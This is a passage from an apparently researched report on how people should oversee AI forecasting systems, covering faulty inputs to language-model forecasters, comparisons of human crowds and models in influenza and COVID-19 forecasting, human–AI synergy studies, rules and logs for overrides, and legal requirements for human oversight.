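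These two questions therefore don't show how a bad machine forecast affects people, or whether people can notice one. On the Iraqi question, though, a reviewer could have found the fault easily by comparing the figure for Iraq in the latest OPEC report with the last point on the chart. The reports also gave slightly different figures for the same past months, a sign that the source revises its figures.

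### Similar faults in language-model forecasters

A language-model forecaster usually gathers its own evidence, so there may be no single data series to check. That evidence can still be incomplete, out of date or about the wrong thing.

Some sources remain hard for software to read. In early 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* reported that most AI agents had trouble with pages that required filling in a form or clicking to load data, and with extracting specific figures from long PDFs. The agents could usually find the same information elsewhere, but they sometimes misread those secondary sources. Something similar happened with OPEC's reports in 2018. The agents also struggled to confirm that an event had not happened when its absence would not have made the news.

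At other times the agent can reach the right source but does not use it. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) analysed more than 7,000 failed attempts to look up current facts. In 20% of them, the agent relied on search-result snippets without opening the authoritative site. In another 15%, it read only part of the right page, often the first few items of a list. In 10%, it chose blogs over official sources.

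Stale data can be harder to notice in a language model's output than in a chart, because the model may fill a gap from memory. *AlphaEval* (2026) found this in research reports rather than forecasts. When asked about the latest funding round of the company Harvey AI, Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures from a much earlier round without warning that they might be out of date.

False memories may also be worse than missing ones. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four language models without web search. For each question, they found the ten most similar past events and checked whether the model remembered the outcomes. The model's squared error on the new question was about 0.020 higher for each outcome it misremembered and 0.007 higher for each one it could not recall. Both figures are relative to events that the model remembered correctly but with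 some wrong details. The study cannot show that false memories caused the errors, because a model may both misremember events and forecast poorly on subjects it knows less about. Still, an organisation could use the same test to decide which forecasts to review, without waiting for new questions to resolve.

Searching for evidence usually helps, but it can also introduce errors. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, compared eight models with and without research tools on 287 questions. Without tools, the models' average score was worse than always answering 50% on 117 questions. Research corrected 41 of those but made the models worse than 50% on 11 others. In the cases that Wang and colleagues traced, the agents made three kinds of mistake:

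- They believed a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date from social media, over a newer official statement.
- They followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, as when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening.
- They applied correct evidence to the wrong case, for example by using the production timeline of one coin to forecast another.

A reviewer can catch the first and third by checking who published the key evidence, when, and about what. The second is much harder because the reviewer will probably find the same consensus.

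Irrelevant or unreliable search results can mislead a model. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news search mostly returned articles about a trucking show with the same initials, and the model changed a correct forecast to a wrong one. On another question, whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, rumours in the search results made a model too confident that they would.

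Missing evidence is hard to spot because everything in the AI's explanation may be true. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts whether announced mergers will close. Most of its largest errors came from information it lacked on the forecast date, not from faulty reasoning. Only 0.1% of the claims in its reports lacked support, yet its first report on a deal covered only about half of the important risks and safeguards. The team had turned off web search to keep out later information, so a live system might miss less. But a reviewer who only checks the stated facts would approve many incomplete reports. Reviewers also need a list of what a complete report should cover, such as regulators, financing and major shareholders.

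### Fitting input checks into a reviewer's week

Checking inputs can be much quicker than forecasting. If an independent forecast takes 30 minutes and an input check takes five, a reviewer with five hours a week can make ten forecasts or 60 checks. They could reserve independent forecasts for the most important questions and the largest disagreements, and spend the remaining time on checks.

The checks are quick only if the system saves what it used. For each forecast, the reviewer needs the sources the system opened, their dates, the passages or figures it relied on, and any source it tried and failed to read. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. One described a bot that counted 29 dots in an image of a web page to reach its forecast. A reviewer could verify that count in a minute if the system had kept the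 image. The builders often tested their bots piecemeal, so an organisation that buys such a system should not assume that someone has already looked for these faults.

A low number of opened pages may be a useful warning sign about an agent's forecast. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, models that read more pages generally gained more from research, with a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings for pages read and improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and improved less than most of the others. Human reviewers should probably start with forecasts that depend on recent news but cite no page the agent opened.

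Running an agent several times can also reveal problems. In the study of automated question resolution, three agents built on the same model disagreed about the outcome of 131 of 1,499 questions (8.7%). Having a person review only those questions would save a lot of time. But agents that all fail to open the same database may agree on a wrong answer, just as a reviewer and a model can when they rely on the same faulty chart.

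Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of forecasts that show no warning signs. The sample has to be large enough to rule out a high fault rate. If a reviewer checks 20 forecasts and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the reviewer checks 60 and finds none, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

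## Comparing the results with disease forecasting and other human–AI tests

Most of the HFC's published results describe one team's system, so they are more credible if other tests produce similar results. Disease forecasting is the closest comparison, because people and statistical models have forecast the same official figures each week. Experiments in which people consult an AI cover many other tasks, but researchers disagree about what those experiments show.

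### The US government's influenza challenges

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a public influenza forecasting challenge every season since 2013–14. As Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, teams submit weekly forecasts of the percentage of doctor's visits that will be for flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead. They also forecast which weeks the season will start and peak, and how high the peak will be.

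One entry, Epicast, relied on people. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) describes how volunteers saw the season's curve so far, the curves of past seasons and a feed of flu news, then drew the rest of the curve without seeing each other's drawings. Epicast used the median drawing as its prediction and the spread of the drawings as its measure of uncertainty. An average of only 16 people a week took part in 2014–15 and 12 in 2015–16, but Epicast was still one of two winning methods in the first season and one of three in the second.

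McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) give the CDC's scores for the second season in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. Their skill score is roughly the probability that a forecast typically gave to the right answer or one next to it, so higher is better. They identify the 14 entries only by letter, but the description of one, which combined many people's forecasts, matches Epicast. These are the national results:

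| Target | Epicast | Best other entry | Simple average of all entries | Historical average | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to four weeks ahead | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.404 | 0.366 |
| Height of the peak | 0.647 | 0.655 | 0.505 | 0.268 | 0.301 |
| Week of the peak | 0.072 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| Week the season started | 0.038 | 0.179 | 0.115 | 0.108 | 0.037 |

On the short-term targets, Epicast, which used a dozen volunteers a week, did as well as the best statistical entry, a weighted blend of ten models. Its highest score, 0.893, was for the "one week ahead" forecast. Because official figures come out late, that forecast is an estimate for the week that has just ended. Epicast also had the best score three weeks ahead, which does lie in the future.

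The crowd was much worse at timing, and predicted the start of the season less accurately than a forecast based on historical averages. Most models also had trouble, because the season peaked in the tenth week of the year, whereas the previous season's peak was in late December. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the curves of past seasons makes them expect a typical season.

Epicast's way of measuring uncertainty probably made this worse. Farrow and colleagues describe a crowd in which everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that next week's figure will stay the same. They all draw the same flat line, so the crowd looks almost certain even though each person sees a 40% chance of a change.

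The effect shows in the two ways they scored Epicast. On best guesses alone, Epicast was closer to the truth than each of four statistical systems more than half the time, and it lost to only one of them on the whole-season targets. But when they scored probabilities, the statistical systems beat it on nearly all the whole-season targets. An organisation should therefore ask its overseers for a probability or a range, because it cannot reliably infer their confidence from how much they agree.

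The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also ran a challenge to forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then new to most of the Americas. Twelve experts used Epicast to forecast case counts for 55 countries and territories. Fewer than a third of the predictions were within 10% of the true count, even one week ahead. Epicast was not among the six winners, although the organisers told its team that the entry ranked in the top quarter.

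Farrow and colleagues conclude that Epicast works best for regular events with plenty of past data, which its human forecasters needed too. They still list handling unprecedented events, for which a model has little data, as a strength of human judgment, and people often justify human oversight by pointing to such events.

### COVID-19 cases and deaths

University researchers ran the human crowds in the main COVID-19 studies and compared them with models that research groups had submitted to public "forecast hubs". Government scientists had some part in the hubs' work. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), which evaluated the German and Polish hub, has an author from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency.

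Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected human forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021 for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Thirty-two people took part, but usually only about six forecast any given figure. The researchers compared the crowd's average with the median of the hub's other models, which numbered about five. Their score works like an average error, so lower is better, but it also penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome.

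In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths. Bosse and colleagues attribute this difference to the information each forecast requires. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, every forecast failed to predict it, but people adjusted fastest, possibly because they knew about a partial lockdown and stricter testing rules. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can calculate many of them from cases already reported. The researchers' own model that forecast deaths from past cases had an error 22% above the hub's, compared with 79% for their model that used only past deaths.

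This suggests a neat division of labour, in which people forecast whatever depends on policy and behaviour, and models forecast whatever follows from existing data. But the pattern did not hold in the team's next study, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), which covered 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. The table gives the crowd's error two weeks ahead, divided by the models' error, so a number below 1 means that the crowd did better:

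| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, absolute errors | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, relative errors | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the UK, the crowd did slightly worse than the models on cases and better on deaths when the researchers scored absolute errors. The first study's explanation could still be right, because immunity was weakening the link between cases and deaths, which would have reduced the models' advantage. But 13 weeks in one country are too few to tell. The UK comparison also understates any difference, because the official combination of models included the crowd's forecasts.

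Whether people or models forecast cases better also depended on whether errors were measured in absolute or relative terms. Absolute errors are largest near a peak, so a few weeks in July decided the result on that scale. The models tended to forecast fewer cases than people did, which helped them when cases fell unexpectedly. On the relative scale, the same low forecasts hurt their scores more in the weeks when cases were rising. An organisation that compares overseers with an AI on quantities such as sales or case counts should choose the scale before it sees any results. It should use absolute errors if an error of 10,000 does the same harm whether the total is large or small, and relative errors if the harm depends on the percentage error.

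The UK study also tested a method in which participants could change a model's estimate of the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), and the model then calculated cases and deaths. Most people forecast cases about as well this way as they did directly, but the method's error for deaths was about twice that of the hub's models.

People could preview the case forecast that their change would produce, but not the death forecast, and they could not correct the model's ratio of deaths to cases. These two tasks are better evidence on how such controls work than SAGE, whose forecasters rarely used their adjustable model. An organisation that lets overseers change an assumption inside a model should show them every forecast that the change affects.

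### Adding human forecasts to disease models

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding human forecasts improves a combination of models. From January to June 2021, 391 members of the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open predicted weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths. The researchers combined these predictions with those of 46 models. The combined human forecasts were about as accurate as the combined model forecasts, although individual people tended to be less accurate than individual models.

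Adding human forecasters improved the forecasts of cases but did not clearly improve those of deaths. The size of the improvement depended heavily on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. The average error score for weekly cases fell by about 8,600 with the best method, but by only about 2,800 with equal weights and only forecasters who had answered everything. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, as it did with the best of SAGE's 40 versions. The study also had only six forecasts of each kind, all from a period when cases were mostly falling. McAndrew and colleagues fairly describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

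In Germany and Poland, adding the human crowd to the hub's models likewise improved case forecasts at every forecast horizon and mostly worsened death forecasts. The model that calculated deaths from cases was less accurate than the hub's combined models, but including it would still have improved them at every horizon. Tiwari and colleagues describe the same combination value in a different field.

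People can also supply a model with information instead of a forecast. In *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts*, researchers asked a crowd how well people were following public health measures. Adding their answers to a model improved its forecasts of US cases one to three weeks ahead. An overseer who knows something the AI cannot measure might help more by entering it as data than by changing its forecast.

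Keeping people involved was difficult in all these projects. In both studies by Bosse and colleagues, the median participant submitted one forecast, even though the UK contest had prizes, a leaderboard and weekly emails. In the US study, 71% of the possible human forecasts were missing by the models' deadline, compared with 34% of the models' forecasts. A paid overseer is less likely to drop out, but a system that depends on volunteers needs to work even after most of them have left.

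### The 2024 meta-analysis and its 2026 reanalysis

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks, from classifying images to predicting house prices. Across its 370 results, human–AI combinations on average beat people alone, which was all the HFC required of a hybrid. But on average they did not achieve synergy, which means beating both the person and the AI.

Combining people and AI tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence produced synergy. This is discouraging for anyone who supervises a strong AI, because explanations are a common way to help people decide when to trust it.

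In a reanalysis published in October 2026, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development argued that this verdict is too pessimistic. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) had released it as a preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. Berger also led the work on the hybrid confirmation tree. The team checked each of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis for whether participants had a chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback, meaning that people saw the correct answer after each case.

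The reanalysis compares results with and without feedback. A positive number means that the combination beat the better of the person and the AI:

| Experimental condition | Results | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
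| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that an AI's explanations help only if people also get feedback on outcomes, so they can learn when the AI is reliable. People who get feedback may notice that the explanations are usually sound for one kind of case and poor for another. Without feedback, people may accept a wrong answer because the explanation is plausible. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations.

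The two teams disagree about how far the average applies outside these experiments, but not about the data or the definition of synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues measured how well human–AI combinations had done in existing experiments. Berger and colleagues argue that people could do better with practice than those experiments suggest. Both could be right, since people might do badly in their first 30 cases and well after 300.

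The evidence for the optimistic view is weak. The only row in the table that clearly differs from zero is negative. The most encouraging row rests on 24 results from at most ten papers, and its interval includes a small loss. No paper compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the papers with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each factor from the original meta-analysis included alongside feedback, and the direction of the results stayed the same. Those factors are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but factors that nobody recorded still could.

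The strongest sign of learning comes from three studies with data on individual trials. Participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, but only if they had useful signals to learn from. When people follow the more accurate source, adding a person no longer reduces accuracy, but to beat the AI they also have to recognise when it is wrong.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about current AI systems. The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 (Neuroscience News, *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*). The press release for the reanalysis describes language models as an open question (idw, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, 2026). A chatbot could give each person tailored feedback, but the person would still need to find out the actual outcome.

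In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it, and they detected fewer major errors. Checking research resembles an overseer's checks on a forecast's inputs, so an organisation should not assume that an AI assistant will make its reviewers better at finding faults.

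### Giving overseers feedback when outcomes take months

Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning, and feedback on forecasts is both. Questions in the HFC's second trial stayed open for 87 days on average, and each question's outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

Suppose a reviewer and a machine give yes-or-no answers, and the machine is right in 70% of their disagreements. The reviewer needs about 47 resolved disagreements to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the machine is the better forecaster. If 20 questions resolve each month and the two disagree on a quarter of them, this takes more than nine months, by which time the organisation may have replaced the machine.

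Practice on old questions would be much faster. The organisation could show reviewers forecasts that the AI made before the outcomes were known, together with its explanations. Reviewers would accept or change each forecast and then immediately see what happened. At five minutes each, 47 cases take about four hours. Reviewers shouldn't remember the outcomes, and the forecasts should come from the current version of the AI. An organisation could also run the experiment missing from the 74 papers by giving this practice to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two halves' later decisions.

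### Where these tests agree and disagree with the HFC

The COVID-19 studies support the HFC's finding that a question's subject is a poor guide to whether people or a model will forecast it better. The difference between cases and deaths seemed to have a good explanation, but the UK study did not find the same difference. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021), which drew on more than 280 publications, similarly found that neither people nor models were better everywhere. Which did better depended on factors such as the availability and quality of the data. Aram Galstyan co-wrote the survey and also worked on SAGE, so the survey is not fully independent support.

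Disease forecasting also shows that inputs need checking. In one example from Farrow and colleagues, the CDC first reported flu-like illness in a region as 6.2% of visits, then revised the figure to 5.6% and finally to 5.0%. McGowan and colleagues found that short-term forecasts were less accurate when the latest figures later changed a lot. They also found that a simple average of all the entries beat most individual entries on every target, which fits SAGE's experience that simple combinations are hard to improve on.

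The influenza results partly contradict the HFC. Benjamin and colleagues found no group of questions on which people or models consistently outperformed the other, whereas Epicast did better on short-term targets than on whole-season ones in both seasons. How far ahead people forecast may therefore affect their performance more consistently than the subject does. But two seasons are limited evidence, and part of the difference between short-term and whole-season results came from how Epicast measured uncertainty.

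The results conflict more clearly on confidence. By the end of the season, SAGE's best version was making its combined forecasts slightly more extreme, but the crowd in Germany and Poland was severely overconfident without any such adjustment. Two weeks ahead, its 50% ranges for cases contained the true number only 36% of the time, and its 90% ranges only 55%. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening such forecasts.

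The way each project combined its forecasts explains some of this. The uncertainty in a crowd comes from how unsure each person is and how much people disagree. Epicast counted only the disagreement. The German and Polish crowd averaged the ends of people's ranges, which keeps their typical width but ignores the disagreement. If each person's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 and their central guesses also differ by a standard deviation of 10, both methods give a combined standard deviation of about 10. Averaging the probabilities, as SAGE did, includes both sources of uncertainty and gives about 14. An organisation that averages ranges therefore shouldn't copy SAGE's extremising, because extremising would make an overconfident forecast worse.

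These tests provide little evidence on several other HFC findings. The UK study is only weak evidence that skilled forecasters make better use of a model. When people forecast cases by adjusting the reproduction number instead of predicting cases directly, the better forecasters' scores tended to improve and the weaker ones' tended to get worse, but the effect and the samples were small. None of the disease studies examined whether directing people to particular questions improves accuracy. They also concerned figures that officials publish every week, so they provide little evidence about one-off political events. Except in the UK test with the reproduction number, people forecast separately from the models and could not change them. None of the disease studies tested what happens when one person spends months reviewing, and sometimes overriding, an AI that usually forecasts better than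 they do.

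## Writing the override rule and keeping score of overrides

SAGE's forecasters submitted numbers and a formula produced the official forecast, so the HFC did not test what happens when one person can overrule the machine. The best evidence on overrides comes from courts, a child-protection hotline and company sales forecasts, where staff have been able to override simple algorithms for years.

### Four rules for the same disagreement

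Suppose a machine gives an event a 20% chance and its overseer thinks the chance is 50%. The published forecast depends on the override rule. The scores below use the HFC's scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better:

| Rule | Published forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer has the last word | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The overseer may move the forecast by up to 10 points | 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
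| The overseer's forecast gets a quarter of the weight | 27.5% | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| The overseer may only return the forecast for a fault, and finds none | 20% | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Giving the overseer the final decision works best when they can tell that the tool is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff followed the tool less often when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

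Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. NBER's 2024 summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

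Some judges may have been in the successful 10% by luck, but the two groups also behaved differently. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on facts the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The other judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. The groups did not differ in years of experience.

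Overseers can also fail by not overriding bad forecasts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Fear of blame may be one reason. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. An overseer who expects blame for a bad override, but none for approving a bad forecast, has a reason to approve everything.

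The courts and the hotline used simple scores. The bail algorithm was based on little more than a defendant's record and age, so a judge could easily have information that it lacked. An overseer has fewer such advantages over a language-model forecaster whose inputs include the news, which weakens the case for giving the overseer the final decision.

Limiting the size of an override reduces the harm done by mistaken ones. Suppose the overseer and the machine are 30 percentage points apart. If the machine's probability is correct, a full override worsens the expected score by 0.18, but a ten-point move worsens it by only 0.02. If the overseer's probability is correct, the full override improves the score by 0.18 and the ten-point move by 0.10. For disagreements of this size, the limit therefore gives better results unless the overseer, rather than the machine, is right more than two thirds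 of the time.

Letting people change forecasts within a limit may also make them more willing to use the machine. SAGE's designers relied on this idea, which comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In one experiment, participants predicted students' results on a maths test and could use a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, the share was 47% with no changes allowed and about 70% whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The groups that could make changes were more accurate because more people used the model. An employer who can require staff to start from the machine's forecast would gain less from this effect.

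The drawback of a limit is that it permits small changes and blocks large ones, which is a problem if the large ones are more useful. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted the output of statistical software. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones had little effect or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin think that a large change takes nerve, so people make one only when they have good information, such as news of a coming promotion. Staff often made small changes to show that they were doing their job. It would be better to let overseers exceed the limit if they cite specific evidence and a second person agrees.

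If the overseer's forecast is treated as one weighted input, with the weight set by past results, the overseer doesn't have to judge when they are better than the machine. This suits a team whose members forecast regularly and independently, but it fails when somebody has decisive information. Suppose the machine gives 20% and the overseer, who has a quarter of the weight, has just learned that the event has happened. The combined forecast is 40%, which scores 0.72, while the overseer's own forecast of 100% would have scored a perfect 0. Overseers who know their weight may also exaggerate to get the combined forecast they want. Scoring their own forecasts as well as the combined one discourages this.

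Under the remaining rule, the overseer checks the inputs and returns a forecast only for a specific fault, such as an outdated figure or a misread question. This rule is the natural choice when the AI is the better forecaster, as the best systems now are compared with most people. However, an overseer can still effectively override the AI by returning a forecast until the number looks right. The rule should therefore require the overseer to name the fault, and allow a second return only for a different one. It should also let the overseer give the AI new information, such as news that a minister will resign, and have it forecast again even if the original forecast had no fault.

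### What to record for each override

An override log needs the machine's forecast, the human's forecast, the reason for the override and the outcome. The overseer should enter the first three before the outcome is known, and the organisation should keep both forecasts even if its rule is to publish something in between. The model version and date are also worth recording, since an overseer's record of correcting last year's model may be a poor guide to how well they will correct this year's.

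Once the question resolves, the auditor scores both numbers. In the example, moving the forecast from 20% to 50% changes the score as follows:

- If the event happens, the machine would have scored 1.28 and the overseer scores 0.50, a saving of 0.78.
- If it does not happen, the machine would have scored 0.08 and the overseer scores 0.50, a cost of 0.42.

The override breaks even when 0.78 × p = 0.42 × (1 − p), where p is the true chance, which gives p = 35%. That is the midpoint between the two forecasts, as in the earlier example of a move from 80% to 90%. For any override, if the machine's number is m and the overseer's is h, the expected change in the score is

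2(h − m)(h + m − 2p)

which is zero when p is halfway between m and h. The overseer here doesn't have to be sure that 50% is right, but does have to believe that the chance is above 35%.

Reasons are useful because they let the auditor separate good overrides from bad ones. Suppose an overseer has moved 100 forecasts from 20% to 50%. In 40 cases they cited a new fact, and 22 of those events happened. In the other 60 they simply disagreed with the machine, and 15 happened. Overall, 37% of the events happened, just above the break-even point, so the overseer looks barely useful. The log can also show how the same opinions would have scored under other rules:

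| Average change in score per override | New fact (40) | Different opinion (60) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | 0.24 better | 0.12 worse | 0.02 better |
| Ten-point limit | 0.12 better | No change | 0.05 better |
| A quarter of the weight | 0.09 better | Almost no change | 0.04 better |
| Last word for new facts only | 0.24 better | No change | 0.10 better |

In this invented case, the best policy is to allow overrides only when the overseer has a new fact. The difference between overrides with and without a new fact is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but a real log would often need hundreds of overrides to show a difference this clearly. The comparison also assumes that people would have given the same numbers under every rule.

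The auditor can also work out how large the overrides should have been. For a set of identical changes like these, the share of the move worth keeping is

(share of events that happened − m) / (h − m)

For the 60 differences of opinion, this share is (25% − 20%) / (50% − 20%), or one sixth. The overseer was right that the machine's forecasts were too low, but should have moved them by five points instead of 30. A share above one half means the full overrides improved the score. A share between zero and one half means they went in the right direction, but so far that they made the score worse. If the share is below zero, they went in the wrong direction. Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* recommends keeping records to see whether past adjustments were too large or too small. It adds that adjustments are more likely to succeed if the person making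 them knows something that the statistical forecast did not use, and if more than one person estimates the size of the change.

Organizations should score upward and downward overrides separately. At three of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, probably because of optimism about sales. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculated this after seeing the results, so a company that banned upward adjustments should expect a smaller improvement. A team that forecasts its own projects could easily have the same optimistic bias.

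The fourth company, a retailer, shows why the log should also state what the overseer was trying to estimate. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff called the adjusted figures forecasts, but they were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not likely sales. People who worry about a disaster may similarly raise its forecast probability from 5% to 20% because they want others to prepare. They should leave the forecast at 5% and argue for preparing at that level of risk.

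A judge who detains more people than the algorithm advises may be more cautious without being worse at judging risk. The bail researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants.

Keeping a good log takes discipline. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four they observed did so effectively. A short menu of reasons (new fact, bad input, misread question, different opinion) and one line for the evidence would be enough for most overrides. The log should also include forecasts that the overseer reviewed but didn't change. These entries show which of the machine's worst mistakes the overseer missed, and make approving a bad forecast as visible as making a bad override.

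### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed general requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether people should get loans or jobs. A company's forecasts of oil prices would normally fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias" and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

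Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but not that they do so or show that their overrides improve accuracy. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The last-word rule fits the text most easily. Under a ten-point limit or a fixed weight, overseers would probably also need the power to set the output aside completely. The same is true of the input-checking rule if they could return a forecast only for a listed fault. They would not need the power to replace the machine's number with their own, since withdrawing a forecast already means disregarding it.

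For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This can catch false matches, but not people the system failed to identify.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the exact Annex III date as 2 December 2027.

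Another EU rule, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts decisions that rely "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person (Green 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). Official guidance also requires human involvement to be meaningful, and some of it treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the involvement is not meaningful. This is a poor test when the algorithm is accurate, because a good overseer will then agree with it most of the time. Setting a quota of overrides in response would make the forecasts worse. A log of what reviewers checked is better evidence that they did their job.

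US intelligence agencies have their own directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), IARPA's parent organization. It makes staff responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and says they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. "Replace" goes beyond the EU's wording and suggests that the human has the final say, consistent with the HFC's premise that the analyst would always be in the loop. The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI's performance periodically. With an override log, the same audits could cover analysts' changes.

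ICD 505 builds on NSM-25, a 2024 presidential memorandum that a new memorandum replaced in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Three months earlier, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was drafting a new policy framework and standards. It is worth checking that the directive's 2025 text is still in force before relying on it.

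### Accountability as a reason for oversight

Many people would object that accuracy is the wrong test. A person who faces jail or loses a benefit may reasonably want a human to consider their case, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Oversight can also make a system legitimate to the people it affects, and the Brier score doesn't measure any of these benefits.

Green takes these aims seriously but doubts that the usual policies achieve them. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely. He argues that such policies give false reassurance about bad algorithms and shift blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them.

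His main example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen the system. A human in the loop can therefore reduce accountability if the organisation holds that person responsible for results they have little power to change.

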